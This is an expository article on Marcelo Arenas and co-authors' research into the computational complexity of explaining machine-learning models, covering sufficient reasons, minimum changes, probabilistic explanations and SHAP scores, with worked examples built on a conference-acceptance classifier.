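# Marcelo Arenas and the computational complexity of explaining machine-learning models

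## What the program studies and why Arenas wants explanations with guarantees

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, a field of computer science, try to explain the decisions of machine-learning models. For example, they might explain why a bank's model rejected a loan application, or what the applicant would have to change to get the loan. Marcelo Arenas, a database theorist at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, takes a mathematical approach. He and his co-authors define each kind of explanation as an exact question about the model, then prove how much computation it takes to answer that question for different classes of models.

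Arenas came to this work from database research. He wrote his doctoral thesis (Toronto, 2005) on the design of XML data, and much of his later work concerns query languages, the formal languages people use to ask questions of a database. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he also directed the Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data, a Chilean research center, from 2018 to 2023, and served on the Chilean government's committee for a national AI policy from August 2019 to June 2021.

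He did not write the paper that opened the program, and the team changes from one paper to the next:

- 2020: Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, put a piece of folk wisdom to a mathematical test, namely that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. The four authors are Pablo Barceló, Mikaël Monet, Jorge Pérez and Bernardo Subercaseaux.
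- 2021: Arenas joins with two papers. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, study a popular numerical score for the contribution of each feature; the other authors are Leopoldo Bertossi and Monet, and the full journal version came out in 2023. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, propose a logic called FOIL for writing explanation queries, with Barceló, Pérez and Subercaseaux as the remaining authors.
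- 2022: Arenas, Barceló, Miguel Romero and Subercaseaux turn to explanations of decision trees that hold with a certain probability. Alexander Kozachinskiy joins them for the journal version of 2025.
- 2024: Arenas, Barceló, Diego Bustamante, José Caraball and Subercaseaux publish a more practical successor to FOIL.
- 2025: Subercaseaux, Arenas and Kuldeep Meel carry the probabilistic explanations over to linear models.
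- 2026: Arenas has two workshop papers, one with Alexander Pinto on a quantitative logic for explanations and one with Ricardo Rodriguez-Reveco on SHAP scores.

### Models, instances and queries

Most classifiers in this work are Boolean models, which are functions M from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1} that take n yes/no features and output 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). An instance is an input in which every feature has a value.

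Arenas and colleagues use a small example that will recur throughout. A model decides which papers a conference accepts, based on four features: whether the paper follows the guidelines (fg), has a deep theoretical result (dtr), has a new framework (nf) and has nice applications (na). The model accepts a paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result or has both a new framework and nice applications. In symbols, M = fg ∧ (dtr ∨ (nf ∧ na)), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". With the features in the order (fg, dtr, nf, na), the instance (1,0,1,1) is a paper without a deep theoretical result that is accepted for its new framework and nice applications. M accepts five of the sixteen possible instances.

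A partial instance leaves some features undefined, which the papers mark with ⊥. Its completions are the instances that fill in values for those features. So (1,⊥,1,⊥) stands for every paper that follows the guidelines and has a new framework, whatever its other two features are. It has four completions, and M accepts all of them except (1,0,1,0).

Barceló and colleagues define an explainability query as a question about what a model does on an instance or partial instance, answered by yes, no or a number. For example, does M accept every completion of (1,1,⊥,⊥), where ⊥ marks an unspecified feature? Yes, so following the guidelines and having a deep result are enough for acceptance. How many completions of (1,⊥,1,⊥) does M accept? It accepts three. Can changing a single feature get (1,0,1,0) accepted? Yes, changing either dtr or na is enough.

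Allowing only yes/no features is a real restriction, since an applicant's income or age is a number. Barceló and colleagues accept it because it keeps the setting simple and still covers a fair range of practical cases. Arenas and colleagues relax it in part of the SHAP paper by letting each feature take any of finitely many values.

### What an answer costs

With four features anyone can answer these questions by writing out the sixteen instances. With a hundred features there are about 10³⁰ instances, and no computer will get through the list. Everything then depends on whether some algorithm can reach the answer without the list, and complexity theory sorts problems by whether one can. The program needs six of its notions:

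- P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. This is the usual formal stand-in for "fast".
- NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard case is satisfiability: given a logical formula, can some assignment of true and false to its variables make it true? The assignment itself is the proof.
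- coNP is the mirror image, in which every "no" has such a proof. Whether a model accepts every completion of a partial instance is a question of this type, because one rejected completion refutes it.
- Σ₂ᵖ is what NP becomes if the algorithm may also consult an oracle that solves any NP problem in one step. Its typical questions have two layers: is there a small set of features such that every completion gets the same answer?
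- #P is the class of counting problems that go with NP. The standard case is to count the assignments that make a formula true, where NP only asks whether there is one.
- An FPRAS (fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme) is a fast way round an expensive count. It is a randomized algorithm that, with high probability, lands within any relative error ε the user picks, in time polynomial in the input's size and in 1/ε.

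Researchers compare the difficulty of problems by reducing one to another. Subercaseaux gives general readers a simple example in *Interpretabilidad de modelos de inteligencia artificial con garantías formales*. Anyone who can add two numbers can double a number by adding it to itself, so addition is at least as hard as doubling. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Proofs of hardness therefore rely on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which nearly all complexity theorists believe.

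Hardness of this kind concerns the worst case. If a query is NP-hard for a class of models, no algorithm answers it quickly for every model in the class (assuming P ≠ NP). A bank can't infer from this how hard the query is for the one model it runs, and the models that people actually train may well be among the easy cases. SAT solvers, the programs that search for satisfying assignments, regularly handle large formulas that arise in practice, even though satisfiability is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their framework, and Arenas and colleagues say of FOIL that its intractability in general "should not immediately rule out" using it.

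A fast algorithm also doesn't make a model easy for a person to understand. Barceló and colleagues rank classes of models by the computational complexity of their queries and call the class with lower complexity "more interpretable", but they don't claim that this is the definitive notion. Most definitions of interpretability refer to what humans can follow, which theorems about running time don't measure.

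### The example as a circuit

The amount of computation needed to answer a query depends on how the model is represented, since the same function can have many representations. Knowledge compilation is the study of representations that make particular queries fast to answer. The most important one here is the deterministic and decomposable circuit.

A Boolean circuit passes the feature values through AND, OR and NOT gates until a single output remains. For the conference's classifier, the output gate is an AND with two inputs, the feature fg and an OR gate. The OR gate has dtr on its left. On its right it has a second AND gate, which takes nf, na and the negation of dtr. As a formula:

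fg ∧ (dtr ∨ (¬dtr ∧ nf ∧ na))

The extra ¬dtr ("not dtr") changes none of the model's answers, but it ensures that the two inputs of the OR gate are never true together, because if the left input is true, dtr is 1 and the right input is false. A circuit is deterministic if no instance makes two inputs of the same OR gate true together. It is decomposable if the inputs of every AND gate share no variables. This circuit is also decomposable, because the output gate has fg on one side and the other three features on the other, and the lower AND gate takes three different features.

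The two properties make it possible to count efficiently the inputs that the model accepts. The three features below the OR gate have eight settings. The gate's left input is true in four of them and its right input in one. These settings don't overlap, so the OR gate is true in 4 + 1 = 5. The output gate combines this with fg, which is true in one setting and shares no variable with the rest, so the counts multiply to give 1 × 5 = 5 accepted instances. Without the ¬dtr, the right input would be true in two settings and the sum would be 6, wrongly counting the paper with all three merits twice. Multiplying is likewise unreliable when an AND gate's inputs share variables. When both properties hold, one pass from the features up to the output gate gives the count, and the work grows with the size of the circuit instead of with 2ⁿ.

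Several familiar models convert into such circuits. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch for 0 or 1 until it reaches a leaf marked accept or reject. The conference could use one that tests fg, then dtr, then nf, then na, and stops as soon as the answer is clear. A binary decision diagram works the same way except that branches may merge. It is free (an FBDD) if no path tests a feature twice, and ordered (an OBDD) if every path also tests the features in the same order. To convert a tree, FBDD or OBDD, one replaces each node that tests a feature x by "x and the circuit for branch 1, or not x and the circuit for branch 0". The OR gate is deterministic because x can't be both 1 and 0, and the AND gates are decomposable because no path tests x again. A proof about deterministic and decomposable circuits therefore covers all three models. It also covers circuits that,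 for some functions, are exponentially smaller than any FBDD. Arenas and colleagues rely on this to show that SHAP scores are computable in polynomial time for the whole family.

### The argument for guarantees

Most common explanation methods don't answer exact questions of this sort. LIME perturbs an instance at random and fits a simple model to the original model's responses. Anchors uses samples to look for a short rule under which the model's answer nearly always stays the same. Practitioners often estimate SHAP scores by sampling as well. All three methods can run on models far too large for exact analysis, but their output may be wrong about the model, and the user has no sure way of telling. When such a method does bound its error, the bound is statistical and depends on how the samples were drawn.

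In the running example, suppose someone tests whether a new framework and good formatting are enough for acceptance by drawing three random completions of (1,⊥,1,⊥). One completion in four is a rejection, yet all three draws will be acceptances 42 percent of the time. More samples fix the problem here, but they help much less if thirty features are undefined and the model rejects exactly one of the billion or so completions. Ten thousand draws will then miss that rejection more than 99.99 percent of the time.

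A reason with a single exception in a billion is good enough for many purposes. The papers on probabilistic explanations partly accommodate such reasons by including the tolerated share of exceptions in the definition. The claim "this holds for at least 95 percent of completions" is then either true or false of the model.

Subercaseaux has a different complaint, that some explanations have no clear meaning. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The map offered as evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map offered as evidence that it shows a flute. He writes that such an explanation seems to need another explanation. Rudin proposes replacing black boxes with interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The program described here raises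 some doubt about that proposal, because it examines whether the supposedly interpretable models are in fact easy to explain.

A formal query avoids both problems because the model and the definition determine its correct answer. Complexity theory can then establish how much computation is needed to find that answer. Arenas and colleagues describe explanations obtained through logic as "provably sound and faithful to the model". In *From Explanations to Queries*, a keynote for specialists at a symposium in Italy, Arenas (2025) defines formal explainable AI as the field that computes "explanations with mathematical guarantees". His example is a decision tree that approves a loan for an applicant with a stable income, a good credit history, low debt and collateral. The income and collateral guarantee approval whatever the other two features are, which anyone can confirm by following the branches.

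Arenas acknowledges that the guarantee covers only the answer to a question, not whether the question was a good one. Arenas (2024) writes in *A Data Management Approach to Explainable AI* that some metrics considered theoretically sound "can exhibit unexpected behavior under certain circumstances", and he cites attacks that fool both LIME and SHAP. He concludes that no single notion of explanation is enough and that users should be able to combine several, which is his argument for a query language. In both keynotes, he leaves open how to present an explanation to the user and how anyone could prove it trustworthy.

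In a 2025 talk in Spanish for a general audience, *La Inteligencia Artificial y el Desafío de su Explicación* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Explaining It"), Arenas begins with a change of paradigm. People used to design the algorithms that computers ran. Now the computer also designs the algorithm, from examples, and often selects which features to use. He says the results are very good, citing an algorithm that classifies moles more accurately than a dermatologist, but that the challenge is to explain them.

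In one of Arenas's examples, the chest X-rays with COVID-19 came from adults and those without it came from children, so he asks what the algorithm had really learned. This example fits his research best, because an accurate explanation of the classifier could show whether it was only distinguishing adults from children. He also mentions hiring software that judges candidates from thirty-second videos, and a criminal-risk system that may overestimate risk depending on the region. A fourth system predicts which students are likely to drop out, and he reports that it has been used to push students out early to improve a university's figures. Even an exact explanation of that model would not have prevented this use.

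These are warnings about use, and Arenas does not propose regulation alongside them. His CV lists his seat on the AI policy committee but not the positions he took there. His most detailed remarks on public policy concern pandemic data. In 2020 he told Olmedo and Martínez, in *Entrevista a Marcelo Arenas*, that his institute had left a government data group because it never got access to the data. He wanted outsiders to be able to audit how public data was collected, cleaned and communicated. He said people might still disagree about how to count deaths, but they would know which method the government had used and that it had applied it correctly. This is close to what he asks of an explanation, though he was not talking about AI.

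In the Spanish talk, Arenas also discusses the limits of computation. Artificial intelligence builds algorithms to solve problems, and computer scientists can prove that no algorithm exists for some problems. Arenas says these limits apply to AI too.

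## Sufficient reasons and smallest changes: which models are hard to explain

Suppose a model accepts a conference paper that has all four desirable features, meaning that it follows the guidelines and has a deep theoretical result, a new framework and nice applications. Barceló and colleagues offer three ways to ask why the model accepted it.

A sufficient reason is a part of the instance that fixes the model's answer whatever values the other features take. For this paper, {fg, dtr} and {fg, nf, na} are both sufficient reasons. The whole instance is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one, so researchers look for small ones. A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one of its features is dropped, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Both of the reasons above are minimal, but only {fg, dtr} is minimum.

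The minimum change required is the smallest number of features one must flip to change the model's answer. Here it is one, since the model rejects any paper that ignores the guidelines. The third query counts the completions that the model accepts, which is five of the eight when only fg is fixed at 1.

Barceló and colleagues study the complexity of these searches by restating them as yes/no questions. Given a number k, they ask whether there is a sufficient reason with at most k features, and whether flipping at most k features can change the answer. They also consider the easier task of checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.

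### Trees, linear models and neural networks

They define interpretability relative to a particular query. A class A of models is "strictly more c-interpretable" than a class B (the c stands for complexity) if the query for A lies in some complexity class while the query for B is hard for a strictly larger one. They apply this definition to FBDDs, which include decision trees, and to perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons. A perceptron is a linear model that adds up the weights of the features that are present and accepts if the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network, here with the common ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero.

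| Query | FBDDs | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete (even for decision trees) | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Neural networks are hard to explain because they can represent any logical formula without being much larger than the formula. Subercaseaux gives the short proof for minimum change. Given a formula that is false when all its variables are 0, a network that computes the same function rejects the all-zero instance. If flipping some of the zeros makes the network accept, the new instance satisfies the formula, and if no flips work, the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for computing smallest changes would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

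Perceptrons are easier because each feature contributes to the total separately. The conference's model can be written as a perceptron with weights 3, 2, 1 and 1 for fg, dtr, nf and na, and a threshold of 5. The paper with all four merits scores 7, so it can lose 2 points and still be accepted. To find a minimum sufficient reason, one keeps the heaviest features until changing the rest can't remove more than 2 points. Keeping fg alone isn't enough, because the other three are worth 4 points, but keeping fg and dtr is. This greedy method works because replacing a kept feature with a lighter one never raises the lowest possible score. Flipping the heaviest features first also gives the smallest change. Here, flipping fg is enough, because the score falls to 4.

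For an FBDD or a tree, one can find the smallest change by working from the leaves up. Each node gets the smallest number of flips that leads from there to a rejection. An accepting leaf gets infinity and a rejecting leaf gets 0. Any other node gets either the value of the branch that the paper follows or one plus the value of the other branch, whichever is smaller. In the tree that tests fg, dtr, nf and na in that order, the nodes get 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the smallest change is a single flip. No path tests a feature twice, so the flips along a path never conflict. A similar pass, with sums in place of minimums, counts completions.

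This method does not work for minimum sufficient reasons, because they must account for every rejecting leaf, whereas a smallest change needs to reach only one. To be sufficient for an accepted paper, a set of features must block each rejecting leaf by including at least one feature whose value in the paper differs from the value required on the path to that leaf. The example tree has three rejecting leaves, so the set must contain fg, either dtr or nf, and either dtr or na. Finding the smallest set that meets a long list of such requirements is a classic NP-hard problem. The same feature may block leaves in distant parts of the tree, so one can't solve each subtree separately and combine the results.

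Neither trees nor linear models, therefore, are easier to explain on every query. Minimum sufficient reasons are easier to compute for linear models, while counting is easier for trees. The minimum-change query is easy for both, but Subercaseaux reports that it becomes NP-complete for linear models, and stays easy for trees, if some features are harder to change than others, as buying a house is harder than buying a car.

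Counting completions is easier for perceptrons than for multilayer perceptrons, although the table lists the two as equally hard. For a perceptron, the problem amounts to counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its limit, which is hard only when the weights are very long numbers. Barceló and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for weights that are modest integers. They also show that perceptrons admit an FPRAS, while multilayer perceptrons don't under standard assumptions.

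### Shallow and deep networks

All the hardness results for neural networks hold even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so the classes in the table can't separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterized complexity, which treats one part of the input as a small parameter, here the number k of allowed flips. They illustrate the idea with two NP-complete graph problems. Finding k nodes that touch every edge takes time proportional to 2ᵏ times the size of the graph, which is practical when k is small, but finding k nodes that are all joined to each other seems to have no comparable algorithm. Researchers classify these harder problems in hierarchies, one of which, W(Maj), is based on the depth of circuits built from majority gates.

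They prove that, for every t ≥ 1, networks with 3t + 3 layers are strictly more c-interpretable with respect to minimum change than networks with 9t + 27 layers. In the smallest case, t = 1, the query for 6-layer networks lies in level 10 of the hierarchy, while the query for 36-layer networks is hard for level 11.

The result assumes that each level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below, which nobody has proved. It also applies only to networks whose weights and biases have at most logarithmically many digits in the number of neurons. It covers only one query and compares networks of very different depths, so it doesn't establish that a 12-layer network is harder to explain than a 6-layer one.

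### Reasons that hold most of the time

The model must give the same answer on every completion of a sufficient reason, so a few exceptions can make the reason much longer. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) study a relaxation that others had proposed. For a threshold δ, a δ-sufficient reason is a part of the instance for which the model gives the same answer on at least a fraction δ of the completions. With δ = 1, this is an ordinary sufficient reason. In the running example, {fg} alone is a 0.6-sufficient reason, because the model gives the same answer on five eighths (0.625) of its completions.

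Such reasons are shorter but harder to find. For ordinary sufficient reasons on a decision tree, a simple algorithm finds a minimal one by starting from the whole instance and dropping features as long as the rest is still sufficient. The result can depend on the order in which features are dropped. For the paper with all four merits, dropping dtr first leads to {fg, nf, na}, and dropping nf first leads to {fg, dtr}. The algorithm works because a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added to it.

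Below δ = 1, adding a feature can lower the share. In an example from Arenas and colleagues, a model with three features accepts every input except the three with exactly two 1s. It accepts five of the eight inputs, including (1,1,1), so the empty set is already a 5/8-sufficient reason for that instance. But dropping one feature from (1,1,1) leaves two completions, one accepted and one rejected, so the share falls to 1/2. The algorithm would stop at once and return all three features.

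They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds minimum δ-sufficient reasons for decision trees for any fixed δ, and none finds minimal ones when δ is part of the input. They leave open whether finding minimal reasons is also hard for a fixed δ.

Two restrictions on the tree make reasons easier to find. The first is a bound on the number of features that appear both inside and outside any given subtree. One can then treat the subtrees almost separately, and both minimum and minimal reasons become easy to find. The second is that the tree is monotone, meaning that changing a 0 to a 1 never turns acceptance into rejection. Dropping features one by one then works again and finds minimal reasons, though minimum ones remain hard to find in general. The conference's tree satisfies both conditions.

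Arenas and colleagues also used a SAT solver on a laptop to find minimum sufficient reasons for decision trees trained to recognize the digit 1 in black-and-white images of 784 pixels. For images that were not a 1, the reasons averaged 3.6 pixels with a 100-leaf tree and 5.8 with a 500-leaf tree, and each took half a second or less to find. For images of a 1, the averages were 17 and 43.6 pixels, and each reason took one to three seconds. The larger tree's explanations were longer, but it was only slightly more accurate (99.3 percent against 98.8).

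The probabilistic version was so much slower that they tested it on images of only 25 pixels, where the task was to tell tall rectangles from wide ones. For a tree with 50 leaves:

| δ | Average size of the smallest reason | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.33 pixels | 0.044 s |
| 0.95 | 7.67 pixels | 33 s |
| 0.8 | 5 pixels | 7.2 s |
| 0.6 | 2.67 pixels | 2 s |

Each average covers only three images, but lowering δ from 1 to 0.95 made the computation take about 750 times as long and shortened the explanation by less than one pixel.

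The relaxation helps far more with linear models. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, describe a model with 1,000 features in which one feature has weight 1,000, the rest have weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. For the instance with every feature at 1, any ordinary sufficient reason must include the heavy feature and 250 others, but fixing the heavy feature alone gives the same answer on more than 99.9999 percent of completions.

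Computing the exact size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason remains intractable even for linear models, because the answer can depend on whether the share of inputs given the same decision falls just above or just below δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that a bank customer who asks for a reason that holds for 95 percent of similar applicants won't mind if it holds for 94.9997 percent. They therefore allow any threshold within ε of δ, and their algorithm picks one at random, which makes a near-tie unlikely. It then ranks the features by weight, as in the greedy method, and uses random samples to find how many of the top features it needs. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε and 1/γ, where γ is the allowed probability of failure. A 2023 result by Alexander Kozachinskiy implies that this relaxed problem is still hard for decision trees, under a slightly stronger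 assumption than P ≠ NP.

This guarantee is statistical, like those of the sampling methods that Arenas criticizes, but the user sets both error margins in advance and also gets a guarantee about size. According to the paper, the computation is already heavy with 500 features, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. For those values, its formula requires more than a hundred million samples at each step of the search.

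### Additive models, ensembles and nearest neighbours

Perceptrons are easy to explain because their features don't interact, and later work tests whether this is true of other models without interactions. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models that add up a separate function of each feature. If every feature takes values from a small fixed set, minimum changes and minimum sufficient reasons can be computed in polynomial time, even when each function is a neural network. If features are real numbers, both can still be computed in polynomial time when the functions are smooth curves (splines), but when they are neural networks, minimum change is NP-complete and minimum sufficient reasons are coNP-hard. This difference doesn't appear when features are restricted to yes/no, because a function of a single yes/no feature has only two values.

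Even then, finding a minimum sufficient reason for an additive neural network takes only a linear number of calls to a verifier, a program that checks whether a network's answer can change within a given region. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that letting even a small fixed number of features interact makes the query Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for neural networks in general.

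Ensembles, which let several models vote, become intractable to explain just as quickly. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that minimum change is NP-complete for a vote between just two linear models, and that minimum sufficient reasons are Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five. Limiting each model to a constant size doesn't help if there are many of them. But with a fixed number of decision trees, minimum change and counting take polynomial time, so they recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Combining neural networks doesn't make these problems harder, because a single network can imitate the whole ensemble.

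A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the majority label of the k most similar training examples. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) show that finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard for every odd k. The difficulty of finding the smallest change that alters the label depends on how distance is measured. With ordinary straight-line distance, the points equally far from two examples form a flat boundary, and standard optimization methods find the smallest change in polynomial time for fixed k. If distance is the number of differing yes/no features, the problem is NP-complete. Even so, for k = 1, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. For one image, changing 13 of 784 pixels changed the classification from 4 to 9.

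### Does low complexity make a model interpretable?

In his Spanish-language essay *Complicaciones y complejidades de convivir con decisiones tomadas por modelos de IA*, Subercaseaux says that the link between interpretability and complexity rests on two premises, that people want formal explanations and that complexity theory predicts what computers can do in practice. He prefers this approach to experiments with people because experimenters have to choose their own measure of interpretability, and their results may hold only for the participants and models they tested.

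The program's own experiments count against the premise that computational complexity predicts how hard models are to explain in practice. An NP-hard query on trees with hundreds of leaves took a few seconds, while the polynomial-time algorithm for linear models performs poorly with 500 features. Barceló and colleagues suggest looking for parameters that better capture how hard a class of models is to explain in practice. They also concede that their comparisons depend on the chosen queries, and call for a notion that is independent of them.

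An explanation can be quick to compute but too long for people to understand. Minimum sufficient reasons are easiest to compute for linear models, yet the shortest one for the linear model with 1,000 features contains 251 of them. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work for the view that people struggle with explanations of more than about nine features. By that standard, the 43.6-pixel reasons for the digit 1 are also too long.

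Model size also matters. Complexity theory measures running time against the size of the input, which here includes the model, so an algorithm can count as fast even if it takes very long on an enormous model. Subercaseaux gives the example of deciding whether an input contains an even number of 1s. A small neural network can do this, but a decision tree needs exponentially many nodes, so an algorithm that is fast relative to the tree's size is useless in practice. He concludes that there is a tradeoff between interpretability and accuracy, and doubts Rudin's claim that interpretable models can usually match black boxes. His argument works for functions like this one, but whether the functions needed for loan applications or medical records are similar is an empirical question.

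Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, object to requiring a sufficient reason to hold for unrealistic completions. Suppose a decision tree distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels may fix the answer for every real digit and still not count as a sufficient reason, because the tree changes its answer on some completion that is a meaningless pattern or a picture of a cat. Adding a second model that recognizes realistic inputs can restrict the query to them, but that model may have to be a neural network. Amir and colleagues prove that explaining the tree then becomes as hard as explaining the second model. The fast algorithms for trees therefore depend partly on including unrealistic inputs.

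The hardness results also apply to today's large neural networks, because a class of large networks that can represent the small ones is at least as hard to explain in the worst case. Assuming P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm finds the smallest change for every network in such a class. Better verifiers wouldn't be enough for minimum sufficient reasons, since a Σ₂ᵖ-hard query can require exponentially many calls to a verifier. But these are worst-case results, so exact or approximate explanations of a particular trained network may still be feasible.

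Large language models don't fit the definitions directly, because they take sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and assign probabilities to many possible next tokens. Applying the idea of a sufficient reason would require choosing a yes/no question about the output and deciding which replacement tokens to allow in completions. If any token may replace any other, almost every completion is gibberish, and the objection of Amir and colleagues applies much more strongly.

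## SHAP scores: when they can be computed and when they cannot

A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles a decision, but it doesn't rank them. SHAP scores rank features by giving each one a number. They are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted it to machine learning and coined the name SHAP. In SHAP, the members are the features of one instance, and the winnings are the model's output.

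Take the conference paper (1,0,1,1), which has every merit except a deep theoretical result. Suppose someone learns its features one at a time. At the start the model's expected output is 5/16, the share of all inputs that it accepts. If they first learn that the paper follows the guidelines, the expected output rises to 5/8. If they first learn that it has no deep result, the expected output falls to 1/8. A feature's SHAP score is the average change from learning it, over every order in which one could learn the features:

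SHAP(x) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S of features that don't include x. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in S are fixed at the instance's values and the rest are random. The fraction in front is the share of the n! orderings of the features that begin with those in S, followed immediately by x.

To define "random", Arenas and colleagues assume a product distribution, in which each feature x equals 1 with some probability p(x), independently of the others. In the uniform distribution, every p(x) is 1/2. The fast algorithm depends on independence, which is a strong assumption because features such as a loan applicant's income and credit history are usually correlated.

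### The algorithm for circuits

The formula has a term for each of 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets. Arenas and colleagues have a method for computing the sum without listing the sets if the model is a deterministic and decomposable circuit. Here is how it finds the score of dtr for the paper (1,0,1,1) under the uniform distribution.

They first group the sets by size. A set's weight depends only on how many features it has, so for each size k they need only the total change over all sets of k features.

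They then condition the circuit on dtr by making two copies, replacing dtr with 1 in the first and 0 in the second. When dtr is unknown, the expected output is the average of the two copies' expected outputs. Learning that dtr is 0 changes it to the second copy's expected output, which is a change of −1/2 times the difference between the first copy's expected output and the second's. In general the factor is e(x) − p(x), where e(x) is the feature's value in the instance and p(x) is the probability that the feature is 1.

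The last step processes each copy from the features up and computes a list of numbers for every gate. Entry k is the sum, over all sets of k features below the gate, of the gate's expected value when the features in the set are fixed as in the instance.

- A feature y has two entries, p(y) when it is unknown and e(y) when it is fixed.
- For a NOT gate above m features, entry k is the number of sets of size k, which is the binomial coefficient (m choose k), minus the input's entry k.
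- For an OR gate, one adds the two inputs' lists. As in counting, this step needs determinism. If one input lacks some of the other's features, the algorithm first adjusts its list to account for them.
- For an AND gate, entry k is the sum of all products of an entry i on the left and an entry k − i on the right. This step needs decomposability, so that every set splits in exactly one way into a left part and a right part, and independence, so that one can multiply the expected values.

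When dtr is 0, the circuit reduces to fg ∧ nf ∧ na. Each of these features has the list (1/2, 1). Combining nf and na gives (1/4, 1, 1), and adding fg gives (1/8, 3/4, 3/2, 1). When dtr is 1, the OR gate is always true, so its list over nf and na contains the number of sets of each size, (1, 2, 1). Combining this list with fg gives (1/2, 2, 5/2, 1).

| Size of set | Weight | Total with dtr = 1 | Total with dtr = 0 | Difference |
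|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/12 | 2 | 3/4 | 5/4 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 5/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weighted differences add up to 9/32, and multiplying by −1/2 gives a score of −9/64. The same procedure gives 23/64 for fg and 15/64 each for nf and na.

Computing one SHAP score for a circuit C over a set X of features requires on the order of |C|·|X|² arithmetic operations. The method barely changes when features have more than two values, except that the circuit's inputs become tests such as "region = north".

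### Why scores are as hard as counting

Whatever order the features are learned in, the changes add up to the rise from 5/16 to the final output of 1. The four scores must therefore sum to 11/16, and (23 − 9 + 15 + 15)/64 = 44/64 = 11/16.

One can also run this calculation backwards. The output minus the sum of the scores is 1 − 11/16 = 5/16, and 5/16 of the sixteen inputs is 5, the number that the model accepts. In general:

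number of accepted inputs = 2ⁿ · ( M(e) − sum of the SHAP scores )

This holds for every Boolean model M and instance e under the uniform distribution. If SHAP scores can be computed quickly for a class of models, and the models themselves are quick to run, then the inputs each model accepts can also be counted quickly. Because this counting is hard for perceptrons, computing their SHAP scores is hard too. SHAP scores are easy to compute for decision trees.

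Arenas and colleagues use the identity to show that their algorithm needs both circuit properties. By De Morgan's laws, any circuit can be rewritten with only OR and NOT gates. The rewritten circuit is trivially decomposable, because decomposability restricts only AND gates. If SHAP scores could be computed efficiently for all decomposable circuits, satisfying assignments could therefore be counted efficiently for all circuits, which is a #P-hard problem. Removing the OR gates instead gives the same conclusion for circuits that are only deterministic.

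### Approximating and ranking scores

Some counts are hard to compute exactly but easy to estimate. The standard example is counting the satisfying assignments of a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs such as (a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ c). This problem is #P-hard but has a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS), which raises the question of whether SHAP scores can also be estimated efficiently when they are hard to compute exactly.

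Arenas and colleagues prove that there is no such luck. For any constant relative error below 100 percent, no fast randomized algorithm approximates SHAP scores of DNF formulas unless NP = RP. (RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes", and most complexity theorists believe it is smaller than NP.)

The proof uses the formula φ ∨ x, where φ is a DNF formula and x is a new feature, and an instance with x = 1. Learning that x is 1 makes the expected output 1, whatever else one knows. If φ is true under every assignment, the expected output was already 1, so the score of x is 0. Otherwise, learning x before any other feature raises the expected output, and learning it later never lowers it, so the score is positive. An estimate with a relative error below 100 percent is 0 exactly when the true score is 0, so computing one would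 decide whether φ is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem.

That question is trivial for monotone DNF formulas, which contain no negations, but the approximation result still holds for them, even with at most two variables per term. The proof encodes a graph as a formula with a variable for each node and a term for each pair of nodes that aren't joined. The formula is false exactly when the chosen nodes form a clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to each other, so the score of an added variable x is a weighted count of cliques. The proof then makes many copies of each node to magnify the effect of large cliques. With these copies, even a rough estimate of the score would solve the NP-hard problem of distinguishing graphs with a clique of m nodes from graphs whose cliques have at most m/3.

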